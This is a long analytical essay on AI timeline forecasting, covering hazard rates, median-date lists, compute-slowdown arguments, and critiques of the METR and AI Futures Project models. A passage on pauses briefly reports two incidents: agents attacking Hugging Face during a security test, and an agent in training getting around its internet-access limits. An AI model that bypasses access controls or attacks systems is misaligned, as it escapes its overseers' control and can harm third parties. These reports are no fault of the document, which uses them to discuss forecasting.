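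| Period (January to January) | Chance of arrival | Average yearly probability | Chance it hasn't arrived when the period starts | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2029 | 28% | 9% | 100% | 10% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 9% | 72% | 15% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 3% | 37% | 10% |
| After 2037 | 24% | | 24% | |

The hazard rate here is the constant yearly chance that would produce the period's total. For the current term it is 1 − 0.72^(1/3), or about 10%. (Modellers who treat time as continuous would use −ln(0.72)/3 instead, and get slightly higher rates of 11%, 17% and 11%.)

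The hazard rates for the late 2020s and the mid-2030s are the same. The mid-2030s look about a third as eventful in the yearly probabilities mainly because the forecaster thinks there is a 63% chance that the milestone will already have happened by then.

The drop from 35% to 13% has two causes. If the hazard rate had stayed at 15% after January 2033, the following term would still have had only an 18% chance, because there was just a 37% chance that the milestone hadn't happened by then. So 17 of the 22 percentage points come from the milestone having probably happened already, and the other five come from the lower hazard rate.

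The years after 2037 each get even less probability. Kokotajlo left 6% to 10% for dates after 2050, depending on whether one uses his own figure or Ord's, so each year from 2037 to 2050 gets only 1% to 1.3%. The hazard rate also falls to between 6% and 9%, as it would if growth in computing power slowed.

Kokotajlo's forecast has moved earlier since then, and in April the AI Futures Project moved its medians for this kind of AI about a year and a half earlier. Earlier dates leave even less probability for the 2030s and 2040s. The top of the range in the November post by Lifland and colleagues is 65% before 2028, which leaves 35% for all later years combined.

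### What a list of median dates hides

Many timelines reduce each milestone to its median date. Suppose a forecaster tracks five unrelated milestones, such as a robot that can rewire an old house and an AI that can run a criminal trial, and gives each a 45% chance of happening by 2060. All five medians fall after 2060, so her timeline of median dates is blank up to that year.

Yet she expects 5 × 0.45, or 2.25, of these events by 2060. The chance that none happens is 0.55^5, or about 5%, so she is 95% sure that at least one will. The chance of three or more is 41%.

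If she raises each probability from 45% to 55%, the expected number of events rises only from 2.25 to 2.75, but the list goes from no events to five. The full list is as misleading as the blank one, because the chance that all five happen by 2060 is only 5%.

The 95% figure depends on the milestones being unrelated. If all five needed the same breakthrough, and happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be only 45%. The expected number would still be 2.25, because it is the sum of the individual chances whether or not the events are connected. Most AI milestones depend on the same chips and algorithms, so a real list probably falls between these two cases.

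The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are close to this example. Multiplying their two answers about AGI gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. A list of unconditional medians ending in 2050 would therefore leave out AGI, even though the experts think it nearly as likely as not by then.

Adding the medians of successive stages can also make later years look empty. Suppose two stages of research happen one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a timeline built from medians has the second stage finishing after four. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, and the median for the two stages together is ten years. The timeline therefore puts the end of both stages in the first four years and leaves the next six blank.

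Something similar can happen in a simulation model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes between the most likely year for a milestone, the median date across all simulation runs, and the date from a single run with every parameter at its median. According to the forecasters, the single run sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of all the runs.

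They wrote the post because several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with the date from a single median run of the new model, and presented the difference as Kokotajlo's change of mind. That run used Eli Lifland's parameters, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

### Why later milestones blur more

An AI milestone often depends on the one before it, as in the three stages of the AI Futures Model. Its date is the sum of the lengths of all the stages leading up to it, so uncertainty about any of those stages makes the date uncertain too.

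Suppose the length of each stage follows a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of three. If the lengths are independent, their variances add up, so the total length of n stages has a standard deviation of 3 × √n years. If a slow stage always means that the others are equally slow, the standard deviations add up instead, to 3 × n years.

| Milestone | Average date | 80% interval, independent stages | Highest yearly probability | 80% interval, linked stages | Highest yearly probability |
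|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2031 | 8 years wide | 13% | 8 years wide | 13% |
| Second | 2036 | 11 years wide | 9% | 15 years wide | 7% |
| Third | 2041 | 13 years wide | 8% | 23 years wide | 4% |
| Fourth | 2046 | 15 years wide | 7% | 31 years wide | 3% |

The forecaster is equally sure that each of these four milestones will happen. But on a chart of yearly probabilities, the fourth milestone's peak is half as high as the first's if the stages are independent, and a quarter as high if they are linked. A chart that includes only years with a probability above 10% will show the first milestone and omit the other three.

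Stages are linked in this way to some extent in real forecasts. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, 17% of runs had a very strong feedback loop after full automation, with each doubling of research speed taking at most about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% did. Fast early stages therefore tended to go with fast later ones, which spreads the final dates further apart.

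Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He partly suspected that a late start would lead to an extremely fast finish, because so much computing power would have built up by then. If so, later steps would partly make up for early delays, and the final dates would be closer together than in the model.

Even a forecaster who knew exactly when the Automated Coder would arrive couldn't date superintelligence with much confidence. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. The remaining 40% covers longer gaps and the possibility that it never comes.

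### How many events to expect

The expected number of events between two dates, a and b, is the sum of each milestone's chance of falling between them:

expected number = Σ [Fᵢ(b) − Fᵢ(a)]

Here Fᵢ(b) is the cumulative probability of milestone i by date b. If a milestone is certain to happen between the two dates, it adds exactly 1 to the sum, however uncertain the forecaster is about when. Uncertainty about dates therefore shifts events and spreads them over more years, but it doesn't lower their expected number over a long enough period.

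Suppose a forecaster is certain that ten unrelated milestones will happen between the start of 2031 and the end of 2060, but has no idea when. Each has a 1 in 30 chance of happening in any particular year, so the chance that a given year contains at least one is 1 − (29/30)^10, or 29%. If she marks only the years in which she thinks a milestone will probably happen, she leaves all thirty blank, even though she is certain that all ten will happen.

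The same is true of the chain of milestones. Each successive milestone has a lower and wider curve, but the curves also overlap more. If the chain continues with independent five-year stages, the expected number of events stays close to 0.2 a year, or one every five years, in both the 2030s and the 2050s. The total is therefore a useful test, because if it falls in later years, something other than uncertainty about dates must be the cause.

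Ord takes a similar view of the wider world in 2035. He suggests that by then an investment bubble might have burst and brought down today's leading AI companies, China might have overtaken America in chips or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have reached double digits. He can't date any of these events, and some probably won't happen. But he points out that the past nine years brought a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and that the next nine could bring a similar amount of change, even if we don't know what it will be.

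One limit of this result is that spreading out a milestone's probability can move some of it past the end of the period. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, did this in August 2026. With his settings, the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In a chart that ends in January 2035, his adjustment lowers the expected number of Automated Coder milestones from almost 0.9 to 0.8.

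Halstead's adjustment for extra uncertainty moved probability from the years before 2030 to "after 2035, or never", which almost doubled from just over 10% to 20%. The share for the five years from 2030 stayed at about 20%.

A wider spread of possible dates can also bring events into the period. If a forecaster centres a milestone on 2070 with a standard deviation of five years, the milestone has a 2% chance of happening by 2060. With a standard deviation of fifteen years, the chance is 25%. For a milestone centred on 2045, the same change lowers the chance from nearly 100% to 84%. A forecaster who becomes less sure of the dates of many milestones centred well after 2060 should therefore expect more of them to happen by 2060.

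The other limit is that some events may never happen. A milestone with a 20% chance of never happening adds at most 0.8 to the expected number of milestones, however long the period. This matters more in a chain, because one failure prevents everything after it. If each of four stages has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the fourth milestone has a 66% chance of ever happening, and the expected number of milestones is 3.1 instead of 4. Doubt about whether an event will happen reduces the expected number of events, although on a chart that ends in 2060 it can look exactly like doubt about when the event will happen.

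### How broad should a forecast be?

Ord thinks everyone should have a broad distribution for the date of transformative AI, partly because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. These are different milestones, but a forecaster who gives a narrow range around either man's date must be nearly certain that the other is wrong.

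Even people who share a model can keep disagreeing. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's median date for AI at the level of top experts was less than two and a half years away, yet his forecast and Lifland's hadn't converged. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

Ord also argues that many of the individual experts are very unsure. This adds to his first argument, because an average of several narrow forecasts can also look broad. He compares three distributions from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected the same year, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

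His own median is 2038 for AI that has doubled the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. That puts 40% of the probability between about 2029 and 2038, or more than 4% a year, and another 40% between 2038 and about 2126, or less than 0.5% a year. A yearly chart would look almost empty after 2038, although half of his probability lies there.

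Ord says that a wide range doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they like best. If a town has a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption next year, its mayor can't act as if there won't be one, even though that is the more likely outcome. Planning with the whole distribution also leads to different decisions than planning around any single date. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so a new book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If he planned only for 2030, the book would look pointless, while planning only for 2038 would ignore the risk.

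The main objection to Ord's view is that a broad distribution can hide a lack of analysis. The AI Futures Project accepts that experts disagree, but thinks most of them haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. As evidence, it cites how their answers change with a question's wording. If so, much of the disagreement may come from guesswork, and a forecaster who widens her range to include every expert's date is copying those guesses. The group prefers to build a model, so that others can see the reasons for its dates and dispute them.

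Its own record suggests that analysis doesn't justify a narrow range yet. In December 2025 it moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up research, and less because of new evidence about AI. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070. By late 2020 it was 2030, it later moved to 2027, and by January 2026 it was back to the end of 2030. A forecaster whose median moves this much should give a range wide enough to allow for further changes.

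The objection is still right that a wide range of dates needs a justification. When Halstead moved 10 percentage points of the Automated Coder's probability past 2035, he listed his reasons. Poor judgment or misaligned goals might hold AI systems back even as their technical skills improve, and the model probably has flaws that nobody has noticed. He also named factors that pointed towards earlier dates, such as higher spending on AI than the model assumes. Another forecaster could produce an identical chart, with the same 20% after 2035, by drawing a wide curve without giving reasons, but readers would then have no reasoning to check.

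New evidence should also affect the width of a forecaster's range. An author at the AI Futures Project said that another year of data ought to narrow the group's range on average, "or else we're messing something up". If a forecaster's range never narrows as evidence arrives, she may have chosen its width without using evidence.

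## Which modelling choices leave later years without events?

Uncertainty about dates spreads events over more years but removes few of them. If a forecast contains far fewer events after 2040 than before, the modeller has usually made a choice that removed later ones. Some of these choices express a belief about the future, while others only make the model easier to build or run.

### After the last milestone

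In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence. Superintelligence is the last milestone on the AI Futures Project's list, so a run that reaches it in 2034 has no later milestones to show. If the chart continues to 2060, its last 26 years are blank because the list has ended, not because the forecasters expect nothing to happen.

Events can continue even if intelligence stops rising. Human brains have hardly changed in the past ten thousand years, and all of recorded history falls within that time. Machines that could not get any smarter could still build factories, run experiments and start wars.

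Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) begin *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, at human-level AI, where most AI forecasts end. They think human-level AI might bring a series of transformative changes, as one scientific field after another makes breakthroughs, rather than a single upheaval. They also warn that superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent and might not cure ageing or upload human brains. A forecaster therefore has reason to expect events after the last milestone, but can't assume the blank years will bring everything people hope for from superintelligence.

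This kind of blank starts earliest in the runs where AI advances fastest. The emptiest charts can come from the most eventful futures.

### Where the computer stops

METR stops its runs at 99.9999% automation for numerical reasons. The cut-off doesn't affect the forecast for 99% automation, but it changes what a reader sees in later years because some runs reach it much sooner than others.

At 99% automation, AI does 99 tasks for every one it can't do. At the cut-off, it does about a million for every one it can't, so the ratio is roughly 10,000 times as high. In METR's model, the effective compute needed to get from 99% to the cut-off depends on how slowly automation responds to better AI. Effective compute has to grow about a million-fold at the fast end of METR's range (1/v = 1.5) and by a factor of about 7 × 10^16 at the slow end (1/v = 4.2). If effective compute grew tenfold a year,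 the fast run would stop six years after reaching 99%, and the slow run after seventeen.

The lines that continue longest on such a chart therefore tend to show the slowest AI progress. Averaging only the lines that reach 2045 would make progress look slower than the model implies.

### The case for a slowdown around 2030

Other empty years are real predictions. Many forecasters expect the growth in chips, money and staff behind AI to slow around 2030, so they expect AI either to become transformative by about then or to improve much more slowly afterwards. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, gives one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026.

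The computing power available for AI grows about threefold a year, partly because AI takes a rising share of the world's chip production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already uses about half of its most advanced capacity for AI, so that share can double only once more. After that, TSMC has to build new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

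80,000 Hours thinks chip production might then grow by only 20% a year, with chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, so compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3). Ninefold growth would then take five years instead of the two it takes at today's pace. Electricity could also run short. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%.

The supply of researchers has limits too. Because ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires a workforce that keeps growing. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. At that rate it would have 30,000 in 2029 and three million in 2037.

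AI could escape these limits by earning enough to pay for its own expansion, or by doing the research itself. 80,000 Hours expects this to be settled between about 2028 and 2032. If AI does neither, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven, and the chance of AGI in any one year would fall substantially.

### How a slowdown delays milestones

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's task time horizon. They assumed that the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve at the rate

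A′ ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. This is the same kind of law as in METR's model, except that compute is the only input.

If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β) × g, the rate at which extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Training compute also grows at rate g if its share of the total stays constant, so effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g. Whitfill and colleagues then assumed that the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power, γ. This gives

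growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time the horizon takes to double.

The resulting delay is longer for more distant milestones. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2029 and every fourteen months after that. A milestone two doublings past that point arrives 14 months late, and one ten doublings past it arrives almost six years late.

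Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030 and assumed the growth rate would stay the same after that. On this path, growth in compute starts to slow around 2028, and AI succeeds at half of month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, the date on the old trend. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

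They tested their assumption about γ on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the groups of results, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The line flattened slightly among the largest models. If this reflects diminishing returns, the delays grow longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

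The dates in this forecast already look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from the older doubling time of seven months. 80,000 Hours extends the faster trend since 2024 and projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in 2028. The link between compute and progress could still hold, unless AI researchers can improve algorithms without much extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues assumed they can't, so their method doesn't apply to the feedback loop at the centre of the AI Futures Model.

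*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, describes a much longer slowdown. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, or 3.55-fold a year. If spending then stops rising, computing power will grow only as computing gets cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. One commenter expected 1.56-fold annual growth, which would shorten this to 17 years. Another expected that if compute growth slowed by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

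A forecaster who accepts these figures should list almost no new capabilities for the 2030s and 2040s. She would be predicting that another advance as large as that of 2022–2028 will take about two decades. People could start checking this prediction against chip production in the early 2030s.

### Replies to the slowdown argument

One reply is that growth can continue for longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examined trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and found no compelling reason for any of them to break before 2030. If they continue, the largest models in 2030 would use about 1,000 times the training compute of those in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, found that training runs in 2030 could exceed GPT-4's in scale by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

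This case for growth ends in 2030, and Epoch AI's figures suggest why it may not extend much further. The world's stock of AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. Training compute can grow faster than the stock because the largest run uses only about 2.5% of it. At 4.5-fold growth, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years, in early 2031. A forecaster can therefore accept Epoch AI's case and still expect a slowdown soon after 2030.

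In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from 2025, Epoch AI argues for an earlier slowdown because investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, and each expansion takes longer to build. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one or two years, and building an advanced chip factory four or five. If each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. But xAI built a huge data centre in 122 days, so Epoch AI accepts that the true delay could be smaller.

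Another reply is that developers will find new ways to use compute. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as compute and staff growing more slowly, nobody inventing a better architecture, and AI companies finding nothing new worth spending on. Developers have already scaled up several things in turn, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and how long a model runs before answering. Kwa thinks finding one or two more things to scale up could keep progress going.

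New methods have appeared every one or two years so far, according to 80,000 Hours, but each gives only a temporary boost. Reinforcement learning could grow very fast while it used a tiny share of training compute. Now that it uses most of that compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

AI revenue is a stronger reason to doubt the longest delays. The 22-year estimate assumes that AI doesn't become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours put the revenue of leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year and said it was more than tripling annually. If revenue reached trillions, the industry could pay two or three times the normal price for electricity and build far more chip factories. By comparison, TSMC has spent only $150 billion on expansion in the past five years.

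80,000 Hours gives a long quiet period a fairly low probability. Its very rough estimate is a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including decades in which the world looks fairly normal. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

Slower progress in AI capabilities also wouldn't stop AI from changing the world. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI task could fall at least fourfold a year, even without growing investment in chips. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. These years would look empty on a chart of new capabilities, even as millions of people gained access to abilities that only a few companies can afford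 today. The estimate assumes that algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, which a shortage of compute for experiments might prevent.

### AI that never improves chips

METR's model and the AI Futures Model use preset compute schedules, so neither accounts for AI helping to design chips, make them or pay for more factories. Eli Lifland notes that these processes take longer to get going than software research, but he thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. He allows for them when he adjusts the model's results by hand.

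In most of METR's runs, research output has risen 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, yet compute growth keeps slowing until 2058. The model in effect assumes that none of that research is about chips. Compute grows about 120-fold during the 2040s on METR's schedule, but it would grow about 14,000-fold if it grew 2.6-fold a year, as it does in the model until 2029. METR chose the schedule for a forecast whose main date falls in the early 2030s, so it is weak evidence about the 2040s.

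*GATE* includes feedback from AI to chips, but this can make a model too optimistic. *GATE* finds that the best amount to invest in AI today would be $25 trillion. Epoch AI calls this result dubious and notes that *GATE* doesn't explicitly include the years it takes to build data centres and factories. A realistic model of later decades has to include both the feedback and these delays.

### No laws, wars or pauses

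The forecasts that the AI Futures Project has made since August 2026 assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't include a law that limits training, a war over Taiwan or an agreed pause. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance before 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of leading AI chips.

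The condition leaves out decisions like those OpenAI made in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

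In September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The AI Futures Model can't produce either pause, because nothing an AI does in a run can frighten a company into stopping. A user can lower the compute by hand to test a policy's effect, but has to decide when the policy starts. A two-week pause at one company hardly matters to a forecast for 2035, but longer or repeated pauses would. If every developer stopped for three months of each year, ten years of progress would take more than thirteen years.

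It isn't entirely clear what the condition covers. If a company stops training because it can't control its agents, a forecaster could call that a technical limit rather than a choice to go slower.

Excluding slowdowns also makes the later years emptier because it moves milestones earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of falling between 2036 and 2050 if nobody slows AI down, and a 50% chance if governments do. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will act, her overall probability for those years is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives only 10%, less than half of that. In *AI 2040*, a treaty delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a year that would otherwise have been well past the last milestone.

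Forecasters may have good reasons to add such a condition. GO-Science left action by the UK government out of its 2030 scenarios so that officials could use the scenarios to test their own policies. If the scenarios already included a government response, it would be hard to see what a new policy would change. But a reader who takes the scenarios as predictions will think GO-Science expects the UK government to do nothing new about AI.

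### Events that nobody has listed

A model can date only the events on its list. GO-Science's scenarios, for example, can't depend on anything beyond their six critical uncertainties. The AI Futures Model's list covers what AI can do and has no entry for a new religion, a collapse in birth rates or the discovery of life elsewhere.

Some events are missing because forecasters have no trend to extend. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI predicted progress only on tasks where AI was already improving. Using simple extrapolation, it predicted that AI would be able to help mathematicians turn rough proofs into formal ones by 2030. It gave no date for AI proving a substantial new theorem without help, because AI had shown little improvement on that task. About a year later, as Genewein and colleagues note, OpenAI had used AI to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that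 a computer can check. Epoch AI had warned that such breakthroughs were hard to predict, but a reader who looked only at the dated tasks would not have expected this one.

The further ahead a forecast reaches, the more events it probably leaves out. According to 80,000 Hours, fundamental advances in AI, such as deep learning, have occurred about once every ten years. If that continues, a forecast that reaches 2060 should include about three more. Most forecasts include none because nobody can describe them yet.

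A modeller could include new paradigms without describing them. Daniel Kokotajlo has wondered whether to assign a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the speed of progress. If that chance were 10% each year, there would be a 65% chance of at least one such change during the 2040s. The chart would then no longer imply that nothing will happen in those years, though it still wouldn't show what will.

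### What each kind of blank means

| Cause | What the reader sees | What the blank means |
|---|---|---|
| The last milestone ends the story | Nothing after superintelligence, with the blank starting earliest in the fastest runs | The modeller dates nothing beyond that point |
| The computer stops the run | Lines that break off, usually the fastest first | Nothing about the world, since progress would have continued |
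| Inputs grow more slowly | Milestones further apart after about 2030 | The forecaster expects slower change |
| The model lacks a feedback | Growth in compute that keeps slowing after AI has taken over research | The modeller left out something that could speed up progress |
| The forecast has a condition | Early milestones, and no laws, wars or pauses | The forecast doesn't cover futures that break the condition |
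| The list of events is fixed | Many familiar events, then none | Nobody has thought of later events or found a way to date them |

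## How can honest uncertainty be told from a missing mechanism?

A reader usually can't tell from a chart why its later years are blank. Someone who has the model behind the chart can learn more by changing one part of the model and seeing what happens to those years.

### Counting events with a longer list

Uncertainty about dates spreads events over more years but hardly changes how many to expect, so a useful check is to add up the expected number of events in each period. In METR's model this total must fall to zero, because the only milestone is 99% automation of AI research and no events remain after it. The check works better with a list of events that can't run out. Such a list could include an event for every tenfold rise in the ratio of automated to unautomated research, as happens roughly between 90% and 99% automation and again between 99% and 99.9%.

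This table continues the run worked out by hand earlier, which passed 99% in 2032, without stopping where METR stops its simulations. The other two rows each change one input from 2030 on.

| Tenfold rises in the ratio | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assumptions | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Human labour keeps doubling every year | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

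With METR's assumptions, the number of events halves between the 2030s and the 2050s but doesn't fall to zero, so the complete absence of events after 2032 comes from the short list. The halving comes almost entirely from the compute schedule. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the count stays level. Extra labour makes little difference.

The experiment locates the assumption, but a reader has to look at the modeller's reasons to find out whether anyone believes it. METR chose its figures for compute after 2030 to approximate those in the AI Futures Model, so they don't reflect a separate judgment about the 2050s.

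### When the hazard rate falls but nothing slows down

In a forecast made of many runs, the hazard rate can fall even if no input slows. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to need only more engineering or to need a rare discovery. If it needs only engineering, it has a 30% chance of happening each year; if it needs the discovery, the chance is 2%. The hazard rate starts at 16%. If ten years pass without the milestone, she will be nearly sure that it needs the discovery, and the rate will have fallen to 3%.

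Neither possibility includes a slowdown. The rate falls because the forecaster would learn which of them is true, which is honest uncertainty. A modeller can distinguish this from a real slowdown by checking the hazard rate within each group of runs. If the rate is steady in every group and falls only in the combined forecast, the fall comes from mixing the groups.

### Widening the ranges

A modeller can also widen the parameter ranges and see whether the empty years fill up. The two parameters that matter most in METR's model are how slowly automation responds to better AI (1/v) and how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). According to METR, raising β to 0.9 moves the median for 99% automation only to 2034, and 1/v alone has to exceed 3.6 to push it into 2036.

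Setting both parameters to the slow ends of METR's ranges (1/v at 4.2 and β at 1) has a larger effect, moving the year the hand-worked run reaches 99% from 2032 to around 2041. With 1/v at 6, well outside METR's range, it reaches 99% in the 2050s. So the model can produce dates in the later decades for this milestone, but those years look empty because METR considers such slow values unlikely.

METR's curve never reaches 100%, so no values of the eight parameters can produce a date for full automation. A chart of that milestone would be blank in every year, however wide the parameter ranges. A reader who saw only the chart could mistake this deliberately cautious assumption for a finding that full automation never happens.

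### A formula that rules out late dates

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* had the opposite problem, because one of its formulas ruled out late dates. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, and this formula was one of the main targets.

titotal looked most closely at the part of the model in which the task time horizon grows until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. In some runs, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon in those runs becomes infinite after T / (1 − d) months, where T is the length of the first doubling in months and d is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. With the model's central values, T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, this is 45 months. The starting horizon isn't in the formula, so even an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work would reach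 an infinite horizon in 45 months, and the years after that would be empty whatever the evidence about today's systems.

The AI Futures Project answered in its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The forecasters treat the doubling time as dependent on how capable AI is, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. This explains the strange result, but it also means that users can't safely change either number alone.

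Widening the ranges would have exposed the problem. The original model varied T between runs but fixed d at 0.9 in all its accelerating runs. Lifland's later version also varied d. Raising d to 0.97, for example, moves the limit from 45 months to 150. The original model could still produce later dates, but only because other runs used a constant or lengthening doubling time.

### One number, twenty-one years

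The AI Futures Model kept this formula, with effective compute in place of time, and its results still depend heavily on d. METR found that changing d could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa gives this sensitivity as a reason for leaving time horizons out of his own model.

A simplified example shows how much one number can affect a forecast. Suppose AI has a time horizon of one hour and an Automated Coder needs one of 125 years, which is about 18 doublings at 2,000 working hours a year. Suppose also that the first doubling takes five months and effective compute grows steadily.

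| Each doubling takes | Time to 125 years |
|---|---|
| 20% less than the one before | 2 years |
| 8% less | 4 years |
| The same | 7.5 years |
| 5% more | 12 years |

All four rows start from the same horizon and current doubling time. If compute growth slowed in the 2030s, the later dates would be even later.

We can't tell from past data which row is right. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, and based its choice mainly on theoretical arguments.

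One argument is that steady doubling never reaches an infinite horizon. Another is that later doublings should be easier. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and correction of mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another.

Titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. This objection seems serious for the next few doublings, even if the argument about infinite horizons is right in the end. Lifland's own estimates also suggest that the formula has the wrong shape. He judged the relative difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave d = 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave d = 0.7. The formula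 requires a single value throughout, but he kept it because he found no better one that was as simple, and used a median of 0.92.

The dependence on d reflects structural uncertainty, though it looks like uncertainty about a parameter. According to the AI Futures Project, when Daniel Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend in the December 2025 model with a steady one, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time seen since 2024 gave 2030. A forecaster who isn't sure of the trend's shape can include several shapes among her runs, and the later years then receive probability in proportion to the weight she gives the slow ones.

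### Running a model from the past

Another check is to run a model from a past date and compare its results with what happened. Titotal extended the *AI 2027* model backwards and found it implied that, in 2022, AI research moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have without AI. The forecasters themselves didn't believe that AI had slowed research down.

The cause was a bug in how the model calculated AI's speedup of research over time. The speedup starts at a factor of 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code treated the whole factor as growing exponentially, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant only the extra speed, the amount above 1, to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 0.87 at the halfway point, or a factor of 1.87. The bug made AI's help arrive too early, and the AI Futures Project found that fixing it made the median date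 nine months later.

After the correction, the accelerating version of the model matched the past better. The forecasters attributed part of that match to luck, since they hadn't checked the model against the past before publishing. The version with steady doublings matched the earliest measurements worse than before.

A backtest can't test a process that has only just started, which is why METR thinks backtesting its own model is probably not feasible. A model could fit every year before 2025 and still be badly wrong about automated AI research.

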